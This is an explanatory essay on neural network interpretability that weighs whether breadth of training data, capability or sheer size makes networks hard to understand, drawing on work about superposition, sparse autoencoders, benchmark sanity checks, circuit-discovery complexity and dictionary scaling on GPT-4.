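# Is a neural network harder to understand because it is broad, because it is capable, or because it is large?

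## Three explanations for why a network is hard to understand

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets them automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Someone who has the network's file can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, and still be unable to say why the network gave its answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow and check.

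In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models scale. A scaled-up model has more parameters, has usually been trained on more kinds of data, and is better at its tasks. Researchers disagree about which of these makes it harder to understand.

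### Breadth, capability and size

The breadth explanation is that varied training data makes a network harder to understand. A network that handles French poetry, tax law and Python code needs internal representations for all of them, and because it has limited room, those representations end up overlapping. A network trained only on photographs of birds needs fewer representations and could in principle keep them separate.

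On the capability explanation, a network is hard to understand when it uses concepts that its human interpreter lacks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write $C_M$ for the set of concepts the machine uses and $C_H$ for the set a human interpreter understands. If $C_M$ lies inside $C_H$, a person can in principle recognise everything the network is doing. The difficulty comes from $C_M \setminus C_H$, the machine's concepts that people lack. A good explanation might teach people some of these, but others might be impossible to translate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call those alien concepts. They do not claim that any exist. They state the opposite as an open conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but offer no argument for it. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of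 such a system. If even that is false, they say, interpretability faces obstacles it cannot overcome.

Size is the simplest of the three explanations. A network with more parameters has more connections to trace, even if each one is easy to explain.

The three explanations lead to different predictions about a program that plays Go better than any person. If breadth makes a network hard to understand, this program should be easy to understand, because it was trained on only one board game. If capability does, it should be hard, because its best moves may rely on ideas no human player has had. If size does, the difficulty depends only on how many parameters it has.

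Which explanation is correct matters in practice. Suppose a hospital wants its staff to be able to check how a system reaches its answers, and is choosing between a network that reads only chest X-rays and a general model that can also read them. If breadth makes networks hard to understand, the specialist is the better choice. If capability does, the specialist loses its advantage at about the point where it starts to outperform radiologists, which is when the hospital would most want that advantage. If size does, a small general model would be as easy to check as a small specialist, and a huge specialist would be hard to check despite its narrow focus.

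At least one well-known proposal for narrow AI relies on something like the breadth explanation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued for developing many AI services with bounded tasks instead of one general-purpose agent. One of his reasons was that people can limit what such a service knows and can do even when its algorithm is opaque to them. This claim about knowing a system's scope is weaker than a claim that people can read its internals more easily, and the two are easy to confuse.

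### What researchers look at inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The length of the list is the layer's width. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces one list per token. Most language models, including nearly all those discussed here, use an architecture called the transformer.

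A **unit** is a single neuron or channel, in the simplest case one number in that list. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected early text-processing networks by hand found neurons whose activity tracked quotation marks, line length or brackets.

A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which may involve many units. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a language model feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

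**Superposition** is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries is a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are feature directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given input. For one experiment they packed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The packing works only because so few are active together. It also means that a single unit takes part in many unrelated features, so a person who looks at the unit alone sees a jumble. (The idea got its modern form from toy models, small artificial networks that researchers built in order to watch it happen.)

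A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It learns to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, which is 32 entries for each dimension of the layer. Researchers call the entries features too, hoping that they match the features used by the network under study, the subject model.

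A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the current word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the information a representation only if removing it also hurts the network's performance and inserting it where it does not belong predictably misleads the network.

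A **circuit** is the part of a network that is enough to produce one behaviour. For example, a small language model uses a handful of components to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### Three meanings of "hard"

People who call a network hard to understand may mean any of three things, and the three need not move together.

*Total work* is the number of features, connections or hours that a full account would need. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for one of the 32 layers of the larger Llama-3-8B. At those rates, covering every layer would take about 1.9 million features for Gemma and 4.2 million for Llama. At one minute per feature, one person would need roughly 16 working years for Gemma and 35 for Llama.

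*Difficulty per part* is how hard it is for a person to explain what one unit, feature or circuit does. The arithmetic above doesn't imply that a Llama feature is harder to understand than a Gemma feature. A minute per feature might be equally adequate for both.

*Unexplained remainder* is the share of the activations or behaviour that the account leaves out. One of the best dictionaries in the Gemma experiments reproduced about 85% of the variation in the activations, so understanding every feature in it would still leave about 15% unexplained.

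A researcher can trade the length of an explanation against how much it leaves unexplained. A bigger dictionary of features generally leaves less unexplained but takes longer to read, and an account can look short and simple because its author stopped early. Any single number for "interpretability" hides this trade-off, so it helps to know which meaning of "hard to understand" each common measure tracks.

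| Measure | What the researcher does | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Human prediction test | Shows people inputs that strongly activate a unit, then asks them which new input will activate it | Difficulty per part |
| Automated explanation score | Has a language model describe a feature, then has a model predict from the description where the feature is active | Difficulty per part, with a machine as the reader |
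| Reconstruction error | Compares the SAE's rewritten activations with the originals | Unexplained remainder |
| Circuit size | Counts the components or connections that one behaviour needs | Total work, for that behaviour only |
| Match to expert labels | Compares features with concepts that people have annotated | Difficulty per part, where experts have a word for the concept |

The usual way to report reconstruction is as explained variance,

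$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average. A related test puts the rewritten activations back into the subject model and records how much worse its predictions become.

Matching a network's features to expert labels is an awkward way to test the capability explanation. A game-playing network may score low because its features are muddled or because they cleanly represent things no expert has named, and the score alone doesn't show which.

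Researchers rely most on automated scores when they compare large networks, since nobody can read millions of features by hand. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that most strongly activated each feature and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of the feature. They then gave a separate copy of the model that description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it which ones did. The score is the share it got right, so guessing would give 0.5.

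### How far the scores can be trusted

A score that measures how well people understand what a network has learned ought to collapse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran that check on Pythia, a family of language models that come in many sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

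- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, keeping only the average and spread of each weight matrix;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it stood at initialisation, before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

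Each dictionary had 64 entries per dimension and used 32 entries at a time. Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one. The model used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the feature.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise control fell to near chance. The randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The team also tried longer SAE training and different dictionary sizes on some of the models, and the overall pattern held.

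The explanation seems to be that text is already full of structure, and a random network passes much of it along. A typical feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers" and little else. Such a feature is very easy to describe, so it scores well, but it reveals almost nothing about computation. Heap and colleagues found that the networks did differ in how many distinct tokens a feature responds to. In trained models this spread grew from early layers to late ones, and some features covered many different words and still matched their descriptions. In the randomised models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs on trained models may well capture learned computation, but the aggregate score cannot show it.

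The scores rose with model size in every version except the control, a secondary result that matters more for the question of size than the main one. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries hold more specific features, which are easier to sort. A researcher who scored the trained Pythia models in order of size would therefore conclude that bigger networks are easier to understand feature by feature, but would also see scores rise with size in networks that had never learned anything.

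Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the subject model. In one version, they kept each dictionary direction close to its random starting point throughout training, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE had a mean automated score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal one. The result is slightly less damning than it seems, because up to 36% of each direction's squared length could still be learned. When the team froze the directions completely, explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE. Still, the automated score is not very sensitive if it changes by only 0.02 when most of each direction is random.

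Their artificial data give a cleaner test because the true features are known. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, which would normally be considered decent. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and the best found 43%. High explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

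Repeatable scores don't show that a benchmark is accurate either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When he re-scored the same SAE five times, the automated explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But he could not check that score against known features, because the artificial data he used for such checks contain no concepts that a language model could describe. At some settings, scores on two other evaluations in the suite got worse the longer an SAE trained.

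Measures that use human labels have done better on the same kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on two sets of labelled images, one of them of birds. Its scores for matching features to labelled concepts were much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations. One rival score hardly changed on either image set, and another failed the check only on the birds. Labels seem to be what makes a measure reliable, but they aren't available for concepts that a network has learned and its labellers don't know.

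Another problem with treating an SAE's dictionary as the list of a network's parts is that the dictionary depends on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only those weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if the vector that detects it and the vector that writes it back were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000, 30% were. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these had good descriptions, so a person reading a single dictionary would miss a fair number of intelligible features without any sign that they were missing.

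Later work makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. (Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's and their dictionaries were smaller, so the percentages are not directly comparable.) Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other runs or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the signal, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also stayed in much the same region of the activation space from run to run, even though the individual features differed. This evidence suggests that the broad outline of an SAE's description is reproducible,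 but that its exact list of features depends partly on the run. Feature counts, and the estimates of total work based on them, therefore also depend partly on the run.

### Why ordinary comparisons cannot settle it

Comparing networks that are easy to understand with ones that are hard seldom shows which of the three explanations is right. Developers nearly always train bigger networks on more, and more varied, data, and the resulting networks are also more capable. If a large general model is harder to understand than a small specialized one, the cause could be its size, its breadth or its capability.

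A comparison is informative when it varies one factor and holds the other two fixed, which is hard to arrange. The Pythia models share a training corpus, so breadth is constant across the family, but the larger ones also predict text better, so a trend across them could be due to size or capability. Separating those takes two networks that perform equally well with different numbers of parameters. Testing breadth takes networks of the same size and design trained on different numbers of domains, but their capability can differ too, because a network trained on one domain will often be better at it than one trained on fifty. Capability is the easiest to isolate in one respect, since snapshots of a single network during training have the same size and training data. But the capability explanation concerns networks that know more than people do, and researchers can demonstrate this in only a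 few domains, mostly games and parts of science.

Comparisons between networks also need to keep the tool the same. Paulo and Belrose's figures for feature stability, 42% for a small model and 30% for a large one, don't isolate the effect of model size, because the large model also had a dictionary four times as big. When they varied only the dictionary, on the small model, bigger dictionaries agreed less. Comparisons between domains have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues point out that in earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one, while on ordinary text the two can be hard to tell apart. The same raw score may therefore be stronger evidence of meaningful structure in a chess network than in a language model. The easiest safeguard, which Heap and colleagues recommend, is to score a randomised copy of every subject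 model as well and compare how far each trained network scores above its own copy.

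## What theory predicts about size, breadth and ability

In a theoretical model, a researcher can change one property of a network and hold the rest fixed, which developers almost never do with real networks. The best-developed theory of this kind concerns superposition and applies to both size and breadth.

### When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough that they could watch superposition appear. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they made up the data. Each input is a list of $N$ numbers, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, which is its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a layer with only $d$ dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix $W$, and then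 rebuilds it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned constants. Column $W_i$ is the direction in which the layer stores feature $i$. Training penalises errors on a feature in proportion to its importance $I_i$, which stands for how much the feature would help a real network with its task.

In one experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition", a small network was trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and did not represent the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

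Two forces produce this pattern. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the training error behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The left-hand sum shrinks as the layer stores more features at full strength. The right-hand sum is interference, the error one feature causes in the reading of another when their directions aren't perpendicular. Without a ReLU, storing more than $d$ features never helps. A ReLU removes much of the interference. If only one feature is active, the ReLU turns its negative effects on other features into zeros, and slightly negative constants in $\mathbf{b}$ remove small positive effects too. Most of the remaining error arises when overlapping features are active together. Two independent features that are each active on 10% of inputs are both active on only 1% of them, so sparse features can overlap with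 little error.

A feature can therefore end up with its own dimension, with a share of one, or with nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out what decides between these. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features can't add up to more than $d$, the number of dimensions. The best way to allocate this limited capacity is to give each additional amount to the feature where it reduces the error most. In a toy model that computes a weighted sum of squared features, this gives an exact rule. Let $v_i$ be the importance of a feature, and let $\kappa$ be its kurtosis, which is large when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from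 it. The total capacity sets a cutoff $\lambda$. Features with $v_i > \lambda$ get a full dimension, features with $v_i < 2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

If $\kappa$ is 3 or less, the band in between is empty and the $d$ most important features each get their own dimension. For a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, $\kappa = 1.8/p$, so sharing begins when features are active on fewer than 60% of inputs. At 30%, the sharing band covers features up to 2.5 times less important than the cutoff, and at 1%, up to about 90 times less important.

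How far these results apply to real networks is uncertain. The features in both toy models are independent, unlike those in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises from their model. But the two models differ in design and purpose (one compresses data, the other computes something with it), and in both, rare features of middling importance are the ones that share space in the network.

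### What width and breadth do to the overlap

Suppose a layer of width $d$ stores each feature in a random direction, and $k$ features are active at strength 1. To test whether another feature is present, a researcher measures how far the activations point in its direction. If the feature is absent, the reading should be 0, but overlap with each active feature adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the $k$ errors together come to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 50 active features, the total error is about 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and 0.07 at a width of 10,000, compared with a reading of about 1 when the feature is present.

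The total number of stored features doesn't appear in that formula. It matters only for the worst false reading, because the more absent features a researcher checks, the more likely one of them is to look present by chance.

| Width | Typical false reading | Worst among 10,000 absent features | Worst among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | about 0.86 | about 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | about 0.27 | about 0.34 |

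More width alone greatly reduces interference. Broader data could increase it in two ways. It could lengthen the list of features, which has a small effect, since a list 100 times as long makes the worst false reading about a quarter larger. This fits a mathematical result that Elhage and colleagues cite, that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Broader data could also raise the number of features active at once, which has a larger effect, since four times as many active features double the interference.

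Broader data will surely lengthen the list of features, but it is less clear that it raises $k$, the number active on one input. A sentence about tax law doesn't activate features for French poetry, so $k$ may depend more on how complex that input is than on how varied the corpus is.

Breadth also makes each feature rarer. If poetry shrinks from the whole corpus to 1% of it, a feature for rhyme is active 100 times less often. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, this widens the range in which features share dimensions, but a rarer feature also does less to reduce the overall error, so training may drop it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, likewise treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. The theory therefore best supports the breadth explanation when people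 inspect single units, since each unit has to take part in more features. It predicts a smaller effect when people look for features as directions.

The example held the list of features fixed while the width grew, and real networks may not behave that way. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with 400 equally important features and about 30 dimensions. The number of available features made no difference as long as it was much larger than the width, and doubling the width doubled the number of features stored. In terms of the example, $k$ rises in proportion to $d$, so a network twice as wide has the same interference and twice as many features to explain.

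On this account, the effect of size depends on breadth. A wider network stores more features until it runs out of useful ones, and after that the features overlap less. A network that does one narrow task might reach that point, but one trained on web text is probably very far from it.

A neuron can respond to several features even when a network has more neurons than features. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can cause this in some neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they also found two other causes, noise and training penalties that favour sparse activity. Features can also be perfectly separate directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to several of them. This is a problem for a person who reads neurons one by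 one, but a tool that finds directions could avoid it.

The design of the network also matters. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features often overlap only within small groups, so with a suitable choice of axes each unit mixes just a few of them. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the features form one large group and every unit mixes many. The two models can use their capacity equally fully and still differ in how readable their units are, and size, breadth and ability don't explain that difference.

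### Olah's curve

The superposition account assumes a network has features and doesn't cover whether a weak network's features are sensible. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who worked on the toy models, once drew a curve of how interpretability changes as networks get stronger. On his curve, very simple models are easy to interpret. Interpretability then falls into a "valley of confused abstractions", where a network is too weak to represent the right concept and relies on a messy mixture of rules of thumb. It rises again as the network approaches human level and its concepts come to resemble ours, then falls past human level because the concepts become unfamiliar.

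In an online forum discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah said he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and asked people not to take it too seriously. He did think there was some trend behind it, and gave examples from image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, a model with no hidden layer is easy to understand and a model with one hidden layer is very hard. Larger networks for MNIST and CIFAR, a set of small photographs, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the much bigger ImageNet collection, is noticeably easier than those, and InceptionV1, a later ImageNet classifier, is easier still. He described these as qualitative observations, neither rigorous nor systematic.

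Most of these steps change size, breadth and capability together. The last one, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, is more useful because both networks learned from the same kind of data, and InceptionV1 is more accurate with roughly 7 million parameters against AlexNet's 60 million. If Olah's impression is right, the more accurate network was also easier to understand, as the climb out of the valley predicts. But this is only one pair of networks, and they also differ in design.

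Olah listed several possible causes. His original idea was that weak networks may lack the means to express the right concept. Another possibility is overfitting, where a network memorises quirks of its training examples. Models trained on ImageNet, a harder dataset, may overfit less. The later networks may also have less superposition for unknown reasons. These causes could reinforce each other, since a feature that detects one memorised example is extremely rarely active, which makes it ideal for superposition. The whole pattern could also be specific to vision models, or to the ones he studied. He suspected a mixture of causes. For language models he thought superposition was the main one, because their features seem to be much sparser than those of vision models.

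Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that the curve doesn't fit language models. Tiny image models are very hard to understand, but one-layer transformers are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. The post's author replied that the curve starts high, so a one-layer transformer could sit to the left of the valley while today's big models are still inside it. That reply reconciles the curve with the evidence but makes it hard to test, since an easy weak model and a hard weak model would both fit unless someone says beforehand where each belongs on the horizontal axis. "Human level" is also hard to locate on that axis because, as the same author noted, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already better than people in some respects.

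Two suggestions in the thread would help settle the disagreement. One commenter, who had found a tiny network for modular addition very clean, guessed that discrete inputs such as tokens suit tidy algorithms, while an image network has to use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. On that view, small image models and small transformers differ because of their data. Another commenter proposed measuring the total amount of a network's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. People can explain nearly all of a tiny transformer, but it does very little. They might explain more behaviour in a large model even if a bigger share of it remains unexplained.

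### Concepts that people lack

The capability explanation, which covers the right-hand side of the curve, rests on the inference that a network that outperforms every expert is presumably using something the experts have missed. When that something has no name, a description in existing terms must either leave it out or replace it with the nearest familiar idea. The better the network gets, the more such gaps its description will have. For a similar reason, Elhage and colleagues declined to define a feature as a property people understand. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structure, discovered a chemical pattern important for folding, people might well not understand it at first.

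The word "presumably" is the weak point, because a network can beat people by applying familiar ideas faster and more consistently. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division with a method that children learn at school. Superhuman performance is therefore some evidence that a network has concepts people lack, but not proof.

The main reply is that such concepts exist but people can learn them. This is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism again, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach conditions to it. A usable explanation must be fairly short, and they suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. They also assume a patient reader who has plenty of time and uses tools to make up for limited memory. Researchers have tried teaching chess grandmasters concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

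If every concept in a network is learnable, teaching makes it possible to understand the network, but the work is still laborious. A specialist who took a month to learn each new concept would need more than 400 years to learn 5,000 of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe a family of hypotheses that lead to the opposite prediction. According to these hypotheses, all neural systems arrive at the same concepts at sufficient scale, because they are all learning about the same world. If this is true of human brains as well as artificial networks, networks' concepts should get closer to people's as the networks grow. Convergence among networks alone would not be enough, since two Go programs could arrive at the same idea without any human player having had it.

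Much of the disagreement is about what an interpreter needs to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate *domain theory*, knowledge of the subject a network deals with, from *model theory*, knowledge of how neural networks represent things and generalise. They argue that a researcher interpreting a protein model always needs model theory but only a minimum of biology, and that the work should teach people some new biology. If they are right, our poor grasp of model theory makes every network hard to understand, whether it plays Go or writes essays, and superhuman ability adds less difficulty than one might fear.

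Capability makes a network harder to understand at the step where researchers explain what its features represent. A researcher who knows no biology could find a direction in a protein model, list the proteins that activate it, and show that removing it makes the model's predictions worse. Explaining what those proteins have in common takes biology, possibly biology that nobody has worked out yet. So if capability is the main difficulty, researchers should find features that they can isolate cleanly but can't name, whereas if superposition is the main difficulty, they should have trouble isolating the features at all.

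### The cost of finding a circuit

Predictions about size come from a separate theory, the study of how computing time grows with the size of a problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied it to multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Transformers contain these networks as components, so the results are relevant to them too. They asked, for example, whether a given network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces its output on a given input when everything else is switched off.

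They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Running a candidate circuit is a quick way to check it, but no known method always finds a correct one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, because there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 neurons out of 1,000 and about $4\times10^{61}$ ways to pick 20 out of 10,000.

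Finding the smallest circuit stays hard even when the network is shallow, the circuit and weights are small, and there are few inputs and outputs, because the hidden layers can still grow wider. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Depth makes at least one related problem harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the smallest change to an input that alters a network's answer falls into harder classes of problem as layers are added.

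The results of Adolfi and colleagues are also relevant to breadth. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, rather than on just one, belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder still, because even checking a candidate means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits match a network on the test data but fail on other data. Matching a network on every possible input is a far stronger demand than matching it on a varied corpus, though, so this is only a hint that circuits covering a broad range of inputs are harder to find.

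Some useful questions are computationally easy. An efficient algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though the circuit may also include unnecessary neurons. Another can find all the neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on a second set. A popular automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues conclude from the method's speed that it probably doesn't find minimal circuits, and that it works as well as it does because circuits with a few unnecessary components are often good enough.

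The running time of practical methods grows much more slowly than the worst case. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the running time of its method, CircuitLasso, which grows with the square of the network's width and roughly with the square of the number of places studied in the network. Making the network ten times as wide multiplies the running time by 100, which is slow but feasible. The formula doesn't show how close the resulting circuits come to the smallest ones.

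The hardness proofs don't settle whether real networks are hard to understand. They show that any general method must be slow on some networks, but the networks that training produces might not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful internal structure, such as redundancy, but think the evidence so far is against it. Engineers also routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems with specialised software, and the single-input version of circuit finding can be translated into a form this software accepts.

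The proofs measure how much computation it takes to find a circuit. A person might need five minutes to understand a circuit that took a computer a year to find. The proofs therefore support the size explanation for total work but don't address difficulty per part. They also don't take training data or skill into account, so the worst case is the same for a bird classifier and a general image model with the same architecture.

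### Predictions to test

The table shows what each explanation predicts when one property grows and the other two stay fixed. The breadth row assumes that superposition is the mechanism. It covers new domains and tasks. It excludes more varied examples of a single task, which the diversity hypothesis predicts will make features easier to read.

| Explanation | Only size grows | Only breadth grows | Only capability grows |
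|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Units become cleaner if the network has run out of useful features to store. Otherwise the overlap stays the same and there are more features. | Each unit mixes more features and total work rises. Features found as directions get only slightly harder to separate, unless more of them are active at once. | No change |
| Capability | No change | No change | Beyond human level, more features that researchers can isolate but not name. Below it, features become easier to read if Olah's curve is right. |
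| Size | Total work rises, and the cost of finding the smallest circuits may rise much faster. Difficulty per part stays the same. | No change | No change |

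## Language models that differ mainly in size

Developers often train a family of language models in several sizes, using the same design, kind of text and training recipe. Within a family, the breadth of the training data stays fixed while the number of parameters grows, sometimes by a factor of 40 or more. If size is what makes networks hard to understand, explanations of the larger models should be longer, but their parts should be no harder to understand.

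### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how many SAE features it takes to describe models of different sizes. They used a series of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, ending with GPT-4, and took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through each network. Their SAEs keep the $k$ largest entries for each token and set the rest to zero, which lets the researcher choose exactly how many features may describe a token, whereas many SAEs use a penalty to push most features towards zero. They set $k$ to 32 for the comparison across sizes.

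The larger the model, the more features its dictionary needed to reach a given reconstruction error. The error also fell more slowly in larger models as the dictionary grew. If the error is proportional to $n^{-b}$ for a dictionary of $n$ features, halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many features, so a slightly smaller $b$ means a much larger dictionary. With illustrative exponents, halving the error takes 32 times as many features when $b$ is 0.20 and about 100 times as many when $b$ is 0.15.

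For GPT-4 alone, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error from $n$ and $k$ together. With $k = 32$ it reduces to

$$\text{error} \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163},$$

where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. By this formula, a dictionary of 131,000 features leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and one of 16 million leaves about 30%. Halving the part of the error that shrinks takes about 70 times as many features. The remaining 0.20 would survive in a dictionary of any size. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected such a floor, and suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary of features can hardly capture.

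The comparison across sizes measures total work and the unexplained remainder together. For a larger model, a researcher has to read more features to leave the same share unexplained, and reading the same number of features leaves more unexplained.

The result is a less clear measure of how many features the models contain. A limit of 32 features per token may suit a small model better than a large one. Elhage and colleagues found that wider layers in toy networks stored proportionally more features, and a large language model may also have more features active at once. If so, its dictionary can stay within the limit only by using more specific entries, such as a single entry for French legal text in place of one for French and one for law. The number of entries then grows much faster than the number of features. In the extreme case, which Gao and colleagues describe, an unlimited dictionary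 could reproduce every activation perfectly with one entry per token but would explain nothing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) raises a similar doubt by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Some entries in the larger dictionaries were new, while others resembled entries in the smaller ones. The paper concludes that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one correct list of features, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. The growth that Gao and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence of how many features a model has than of the claim that large models need more features than small ones under the same limit.

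Comparisons that don't fix the number of active features can give the opposite result. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared published SAEs for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and found lower error for the larger models. But a typical feature was active about 100 times as often in the Gemma SAE as in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the trend to this difference. The three models also come from different developers, who trained them on different data.

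### Putting the dictionary back into GPT-4

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features and learned from 40 billion tokens. Large SAEs often have many dead features, which stop responding to any input during training, but only 7% of this one's features were dead, leaving about 15 million. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 125 working years, and they cover only one layer of the model.

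To see how much of GPT-4's behaviour the dictionary captured, the team put the dictionary's reconstruction back into the model at that layer. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the computation used in its main training run.

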